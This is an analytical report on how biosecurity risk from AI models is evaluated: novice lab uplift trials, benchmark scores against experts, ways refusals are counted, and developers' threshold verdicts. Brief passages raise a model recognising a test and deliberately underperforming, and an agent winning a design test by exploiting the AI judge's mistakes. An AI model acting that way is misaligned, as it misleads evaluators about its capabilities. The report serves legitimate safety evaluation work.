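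| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists overestimated how well both groups would do by the most, perhaps because people who do this work routinely forget how hard it is for a beginner. Yet they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, and the ratio they predicted, 1.3, is almost the same as the later pooled estimate for the core sequence. There were only 17 virologists, so the match may be a coincidence.

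Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters also predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core sequence if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have often risen faster than forecasters expected.

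### Failures that began on a screen

A natural explanation for the weak result is that a chatbot can't teach manual skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping.

However, some of the failures had nothing to do with manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to study one part of the cloning task that participants could do entirely on a computer. In this part, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them.

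The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, but many of them had also requested incorrect pieces. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt, only 33 had the right pieces. Of those, 29 also had a workable method, and 12 people succeeded overall.

The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%) among people with a workable plan, rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the AI group, compared with the control group's 18%. This is probably an overestimate, because people who planned well may also have been better at the bench. The figures cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether using the models made planning errors more or less common.

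The models caused some of these errors by giving wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models performed much worse with poorly written questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore show more uplift even if AI had become no better at teaching manual skills.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, December 2025) describes a much smaller pilot trial. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and five also used ChatGPT o1. They had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days.

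| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

AI looks most helpful at the first attempt, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, so the control group sometimes had expert help. This probably made the task easier than it would be alone and may have hidden some of AI's benefit.

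Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because AI can't raise a success rate that is already high. Such tasks are good for detecting a large effect, but the larger trial shows the risk that nearly everyone in both groups will fail if AI helps only a little.

Their proposal to divide the work into independent segments deals with this problem better, because each participant would attempt every segment, even after failing the one before. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who failed at cell culture never got to try virus production, so the researchers could not learn whether AI would have helped those participants with it.

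The Los Alamos team also argues that uplift studies should focus on how AI helps or hinders people, rather than on statistical significance. Watching participants revealed problems that a success rate would not show. In preparatory sessions, an earlier version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. During the pilot, users reported that o1's long answers slowed them down. Such observations can help explain a result, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still needs an estimate of how many more people succeed.

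### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Luca Righetti, who worked on the larger trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during that trial. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check whether faster computer-based tests are still a good guide.

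The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Righetti sees the need for skilled staff as a greater obstacle than the cost, since the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly easy.

Without a new trial, the evidence on newer models is indirect and mixed. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), which tested complete cloning plans, found that leading models can do many individual operations but do not reliably combine them into a working plan. A failed plan typically looks complete and well reasoned, and only someone who knows the work can see the mistake. This is consistent with the finding that 2026 models avoid several of the errors in the transcripts, because a model can improve at one decision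 and still get another wrong. A novice would have trouble noticing either kind of error.

Computer-based tests can also underestimate what works in a laboratory. Liu and colleagues used scripts written by a language model to run a real liquid-handling robot in three experiments, and DNA assembly succeeded in all three. The model did better than in the simulator, probably because it had not always checked its own work there. In the laboratory, it received error messages until the script ran, and it consistently fixed the errors in one round. Three runs are very few, and the study did not test novices, but a robot could remove some of the manual work that holds novices back.

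### Should the participants be experienced biologists?

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to test, because trained biologists should benefit from a model before novices do. Developers who wait for novices to succeed may recognise the risk too late. Past attackers have also had relevant training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the US government attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to one of its own biodefence researchers.

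Experienced biologists are harder to compare, because one may have three years of practice and another twenty. A crossover design avoids this problem by comparing each biologist's work with AI to their own work without it. A random half of the biologists use AI for the first task, and the rest use it for the second.

Alternating whether biologists use AI on the first or second task cancels the effect of practice. Suppose AI saves eight hours on a task, and practice saves four hours on whichever task comes second. Biologists who use AI on the second task finish it 12 hours faster than the first, while those who use AI on the first task finish it only four hours faster than the second. The average is eight hours, the true effect of AI. Anything people learned from the model during the first task could still distort the result. Researchers would probably have to measure time or quality, because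 most experienced biologists would complete a routine task with or without AI.

Trials with experts are harder to run for threats that involve designing something new. Righetti points out that expert teams are hard to recruit, success in novel research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. AI may also give experts only modest uplift in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

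The main argument for studying novices is that there are many of them. Suppose one adult in a million would try to cause mass harm. A country with 100 million adults would have 100 such people, but on average only 0.1 of them would be among its 100,000 most highly trained biologists. Even if a novice had a 1% chance of success and an expert 50%, novices would account for 20 times as many expected successes as experts. The comparison changes if experts can do far more damage, or if dangerous groups recruit them.

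Novices are also closer than experts to the people with basic technical backgrounds described in the thresholds. Jia and colleagues argue that many people can acquire basic laboratory competence, noting that American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022. A sensible next group to test would be recent biology graduates with some laboratory experience, who fall between the novices in the published trials and the specialists that critics want to test.

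### How both results can be right

Chan and colleagues compare the laboratory trial with Zhang and colleagues' results and suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. On the computer, AI made novices' answers about 3.4 times as likely to be correct (range roughly 2.4 to 5.4). This range barely overlaps with the range for a typical laboratory task (0.74 to 2.62), so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

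Participants in the two studies had different tasks. In the laboratory, novices had to work out for themselves what to ask, judge the answers and then do the procedures by hand. They also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, which gave the control group plenty of time to find a standard method online.

A large advantage in a computer-based comparison can shrink in the laboratory. Suppose, for example, that anyone with a workable plan has a 20% chance of carrying it out, with or without AI.

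| Situation | Workable plan without AI | Workable plan with AI | Final success without AI | Final success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little time to plan | 20% | 70% | 4% | 14% | 3.5 |
| Weeks to plan | 50% | 70% | 10% | 14% | 1.4 |

In the top row, the difficulty of the physical work reduces the gap from 50 percentage points to 10 but leaves the ratio at 3.5. A trial with 76 people in each group would still have about a 70% chance of detecting AI's benefit. In the bottom row, the control group has time to catch up on planning, and the ratio falls to 1.4. The same trial would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the benefit, even though the model's plans are just as good.

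Researchers could test this explanation by giving a checked plan to a random half of each group. If AI helps only with planning, as in the example, people with a checked plan would succeed 20% of the time whether or not they had AI. If people with both a checked plan and AI still did better than those with only the plan, AI would also be helping with the physical work.

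## Judging agents that outscore the experts

By late 2026, leading models had outscored essentially every expert who took SecureBio's knowledge tests. In April, GPT-5.5 outscored all but one expert, who had answered only two questions, and in June, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored all of them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test for Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Experts average about 22% on that test.

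Once a model outscores experts, comparing it with the same experts again would reveal little about whether it is dangerous, or more dangerous than the previous model. Evaluators are therefore trying other points of comparison, and developers rely more on experts' opinions of a model than on experts' scores.

### Few experts have tried the agent tasks

These leads over experts come from tests in which a model answers questions. Far fewer experts have attempted the longer tasks, in which an agent has to choose and run tools.

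SecureBio's ABLE suite has nine such tasks, which follow a protein design project from planning to checking the finished designs. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives expert baselines for three of them. GPT-5.5 explicitly refused in every run of one of those three, so it has no refusal-corrected score there, leaving at most two tasks for comparing the model with experts. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol later outscored other models on every ABLE task it did not refuse, but that is not a comparison with experts.

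*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether seven agents could choose suitable biological design software and operate two of the tools. Many scored at or near 80% on questions about which tool performs a given function, but all of them did worse when the question described a realistic project. The study's key findings include no human scores, so a reader can't tell from them whether a protein designer would beat 80% or how well a novice with a search engine would do.

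The researchers varied how much biological detail they put in the agent's instructions instead of recruiting people with different levels of training. More detail helped on only some tasks. But a fixed set of instructions is a poor substitute for a user, who can read an error message and ask a follow-up question. Lee and colleagues found that agents often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unattended, which a person with some computing experience might have corrected. They conclude that agents may make the tools easier for non-experts to use, but only a trial with non-experts could confirm this.

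### When every new model passes

The table shows scores on the Virology Capabilities Test for four successive OpenAI models. The third score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the others from SecureBio's reports.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 52.0% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | About 54% | +2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 57.8% | +4 |
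| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About 61% | +3 |

GPT-5.5 was already at the 100th percentile of the experts tested, so the percentile could not rise as later models improved. The raw score still rose from 52% to 61%, but it is hard to say how much that gain matters. If a typical question has five statements and a model must judge all of them correctly, the gain means it judges each statement correctly about 91% of the time instead of 88%.

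Outscoring the experts is also weaker evidence of danger once nearly every model does it. Suppose an evaluator thinks that one new model in ten would seriously help a novice build a weapon, and that any such model would outscore the experts. If only 10% of the other models also outscore them, a pass raises the evaluator's estimate that a model is dangerous from 10% to 53%. If 90% of the others do, it rises only to 11%. A fail would still rule out this danger in either case, because the example assumes that every dangerous model passes.

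### Problems that defeated the experts

A benchmark can measure ability beyond the experts' by including questions they couldn't answer, such as the 23 in Anthropic's BioMysteryBench that its panel of up to five experts failed to solve. The question writers could include problems beyond human ability because the answers come from known facts about the data, such as which gene the experimenters had switched off. Each writer also had to supply an analysis showing that the data contain the answer.

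The experts may have been unlucky on some of the 23 questions that none of them solved. If five experts each had an independent 25% chance of solving any question, all five would fail on about 24% of the questions, or about 23 of the benchmark's 99, even if every question were equally hard. A second panel with the same odds would solve about three-quarters of those 23. The Decoder notes that a larger or differently composed panel might have solved some. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models also do much worse on these questions. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on the questions that experts solved and 29.6% on the others.

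Anthropic had each model try every question five times and had Mythos Preview analyse how consistent the results were. Of the expert-solved questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% reliably, meaning at least four times out of five. On the harder set, that share fell to 44%, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 solved another 44% of the questions it got right at all only once or twice. Together with its average of 23.5% on that set, these shares imply that it solved nine of the 23 harder questions at least once and only four reliably.

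Four is still more than the panel managed, but occasional successes are of little use without an answer key to identify them. Evaluators who use such questions should report how many a model solves reliably as well as its average score. They should also say how they count refusals, because Vals AI, which runs the benchmark independently, treats a refused question as a failure.

Asking experts how hard a problem is is cheaper than having them attempt it. OpenAI sent 82 of the 129 questions in GeneBench-Pro to outside specialists, who checked whether the problems were realistic and the methods appropriate. One reviewer thought the problems would challenge a graduate student working without repeated feedback from a supervisor. Such reviews can catch bad questions, but they are an unreliable substitute for a human score. The virologists who forecast the laboratory trial overestimated how many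 novices would succeed, and reviewers can also misjudge how well their own colleagues would do.

### Published tools as the reference

In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an agent reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and tries to rebuild the tool. SecureBio compares the copy's performance with the original researchers' published results. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original performance on average, and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards recovered between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task.

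Using published tools as the reference has two advantages. Skilled people built each tool at their own pace with their usual software, and few paid volunteers can match the result. An agent can also score above 100%, so scores won't reach a ceiling as quickly as they would on a question set.

An agent that reaches 82% of a tool's performance can't be scored against an expert on that basis, because the original researchers had to invent the method, while the agent has their paper. A fairer human comparison would give the same paper to a computational biologist who had never seen the tool. That person might reach 60% or 95% of the tool's performance.

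The percentage also depends on how well a trivial method would do. Suppose a published tool is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task, and an agent's copy is right 74% of the time. The copy has 82% of the original's accuracy. But guessing would be right half the time, so the copy has only 60% of the original's advantage over guessing (24 points out of 40).

In a test of DNA sequence design, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with Ledidi, a free, published design program. OpenAI had decided that a 90% win rate would indicate a worrying capability, and Astra won about 11% of the time. A model that outscores virologists can therefore still lose badly to free software on a specialised task. OpenAI is now retiring the test because another AI model judged the designs, and an agent could win by exploiting that model's mistakes without producing DNA that works better.

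### Assisted experts and expert teams

When an agent outscores experts working alone, an evaluator can test whether experts can still improve on its results. The test requires scores for the agent alone and for experts who use it. The scores below are invented.

| | Agent alone | Expert with agent | What the expert adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Newer model | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

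An older and a newer agent might both be at the 100th percentile of unassisted experts, but only the newer one does nearly as well without an expert as with one. That difference matters for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns models that can substitute for scarce expertise. The comparison needs a task that leaves room for improvement, because an expert can't add much to an agent that already scores 0.99. The nearest published example is Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview, in which the agent alone made about as few critical errors as biologists using it.

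Most of the other evidence on assisted experts is informal. Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. In one conversation, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a follow-up study that was still unpublished. The exercise had no control group, so it can't show how many virologists would have proposed the same experiments from the same material.

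Teams are a more demanding reference than individuals. If a test is divided equally among four specialties, and each expert solves 60% of the questions in their own field and 10% of the rest, any one expert scores 22.5% overall. A team that passes each question to the right specialist scores 60%. An agent that scores 50% would therefore outscore every individual but not the team.

SecureBio's virologists answered questions from their own specialties, so this objection applies less to their baseline. It is more serious for long agent tasks, where one person has to do the biology, the statistics and the programming. Using a panel, as BioMysteryBench does, doesn't fully resolve it either, because a real team has to agree on which answer to submit.

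### Earlier models

The easiest comparison to make is with the previous model. It can take the whole test many times, so even small changes are measurable. SecureBio compared GPT-6.2 Astra with its predecessor and found mixed changes rather than a distinct step up in biological ability. The new model improved a little on the two virology tests and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but scored lower on molecular biology and World Class Biology.

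An earlier model's score can also differ between reports. SecureBio measured a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on World Class Biology. Its later report put GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. On ReproBAIT, Sol averages 82% in SecureBio's report but 69% in OpenAI's comparison with GPT-6 Astra on six shared tasks. The tasks, software or model versions presumably differed. Astra's 83% is therefore 14 points above Sol's score in OpenAI's comparison but only one point above its score in SecureBio's report.

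### From scores to verdicts

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High for biology and chemistry, but not Critical. For the High rating, it relied mainly on four question sets and compared the model with strong experts rather than average ones. On three sets, the score to beat was that of the expert at the 80th percentile. On the tacit knowledge set, it was the score from using the experts' most common answer to each question.

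The table shows how much the score depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI reports Astra's original score and a score that counts refusals as correct. The column that excludes refusals is calculated from those two scores.

| Question set | Expert mark | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 43% | 45% |
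| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 86% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 57% | 63% |

Astra passes two of the sets and fails one no matter how refusals are counted, but its result on the tacit knowledge set depends on how they are counted. It answered 38 of that set's 60 questions correctly and refused 16, so it would have needed to get ten of those 16 right to reach the mark. It got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, so it would quite likely have managed ten of the 16, unless it refused the hardest questions.

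Astra beats strong scientists at finding errors in unpublished protocols, which depend on hands-on experience, so its failure on published ones is surprising. It may well have beaten the average scientist on that test too, because the baseline has 19 scientists and the 80th percentile is roughly the fourth-best score. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four sets, tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, because models may have exhausted them, which would leave one set that Astra passes and one that it fails.

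None of these tests involves novices, although the High threshold concerns them. OpenAI connects the tests to the threshold by hypothesizing that novices are held back mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. If so, a model that troubleshoots like an expert might supply what they lack. OpenAI calls the High label precautionary and says that further uplift studies in the laboratory may change it.

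OpenAI reports no human scores on the four tests it used for the Critical threshold. Experts instead helped decide what score would be worrying.

| What the model predicts | Mark | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a harmless gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well coronaviruses enter cells from different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
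| Which mutations appear in viruses of bacteria and in their host | 9.40 or less | 12.58 |

Guidance from internal and external experts informed the first mark, and a survey of 14 outside experts informed the other three. Astra missed all four, three of them by a wide margin, so OpenAI concluded that the model didn't need to be treated as Critical. If the mark on the first test had been 0.50, Astra would have passed it, and so would the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored almost the same.

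OpenAI describes the marks as preliminary and expects to change them. Asking experts to set a mark is reasonable when no one knows what score a dangerous model would get. But specialists could also take the tests with their usual software, and their scores would show whether 0.60 is typical for a professional or higher than any of them can reach.

Astra produced the first answer to earn full credit on both criteria of SecureBio's synthesis screening task. When SecureBio's experts reviewed the answer after scoring, they had doubts about its efficiency and reliability and were unsure whether it would work in practice.

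#### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI also rated Astra's successor High but not Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that its results fell slightly on the tests for High and improved slightly on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical label but is not confident, partly because the model might recognise a test and deliberately do worse. Human baselines have no close equivalent of this problem, because a bored volunteer may not try hard but has little reason to hide a skill.

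OpenAI also ran newer tests, which Turner (2026) quotes at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, the model had to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human help. This test comes closer to the autonomous part of the Critical threshold than any question set, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

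In another test, the model had to predict whether experiments would support particular hypotheses. The test used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Other scientists in the same fields could make the same predictions. This would be an easy human baseline to collect, but it would be imprecise. If someone got 15 of the 21 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would be about 50% to 86%.

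OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to assess what these measurements could not. They used a version of the model without safeguards and gave it brief, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Their judgement matters because the Critical threshold concerns new threats, and people with their knowledge can recognise a dangerous idea that no answer key contains. But only two people made this judgement, using one style of prompting, and outsiders can't check it because publishing the details could be dangerous. An expert who gave more directive prompts might have got more out of the model.

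#### Claude Mythos 5

According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met its CB-1 threshold for known weapons but not its CB-2 threshold for novel ones. The company still introduced protective measures for both. Beating ordinary experts on knowledge tests would not have been enough to show that the model met CB-2.

The site argues that gaps in measurement bias verdicts towards "not crossed", because a developer that can't measure a capability has no evidence that a model has it. It suggests intermediate warning levels that would trigger some action before the evidence is complete. Anthropic's decision to protect against both threats has a similar effect, because it reduces the damage from a wrong verdict on CB-2.

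The bias is easier to see in OpenAI's decisions. When OpenAI is unsure whether a model has crossed the High threshold, it applies the label until it has better evidence that the model has not. For the Critical threshold, it treats a model that misses a set of provisional marks as not having crossed. OpenAI therefore needs more evidence to act at the Critical threshold, even though that threshold covers the worse outcome and has weaker measurements.

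### Is precaution right once experts are beaten?

OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as the kind of precaution needed to reduce these risks.

The case for precaution is that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could do much more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do one unit of harm through lost research, and releasing a dangerous model without them does 50. Safeguards that always work are then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. If they prevent only half of the harm, the threshold is 4%. The evaluator in the earlier example, who started at 10% and moved to 11% after the model beat the experts, should have wanted safeguards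 both before and after the test. The expert comparison hardly affects the decision here, so a developer shouldn't present it as the main reason.

Critics can reply that the 10% is too high because expert-beating scores overstate what people can do with a model. Their best evidence is the laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better on the main measure. Everyday laboratory work is also messier than most tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks with raw data, because benchmarks built on figures selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Refusal-corrected scores also leave out the effect of the full safeguards that most users face.

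Safeguards can change faster than capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the synthesis screening task (69.8% against 72.8%, both without safeguards). But with only the external filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests, whereas its predecessors had refused all of them. The capability scores alone would not have revealed this change. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

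Precaution may also hinder legitimate users less than critics fear. In SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, the model answered 99% of the safe prompts, though specialists probably face more refusals because their legitimate questions more often resemble dangerous ones. The model refused only 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%, so a High label doesn't guarantee strong protection.

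The case for precaution is stronger for the thresholds that concern known weapons. The laboratory trial tested mid-2025 models and was too small to rule out a doubling of success, and the burden of moderately good safeguards is small compared with the harm they might prevent. The critics are more convincing about novel weapons, because outscoring virologists on troubleshooting questions is weak evidence that a model can invent anything.

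A precautionary label should still be open to revision, but few developers say what evidence would lead them to remove it. OpenAI at least names further laboratory uplift studies as the kind of evidence needed. It could also state in advance how large an uplift would be acceptable and how precisely a trial must measure it.
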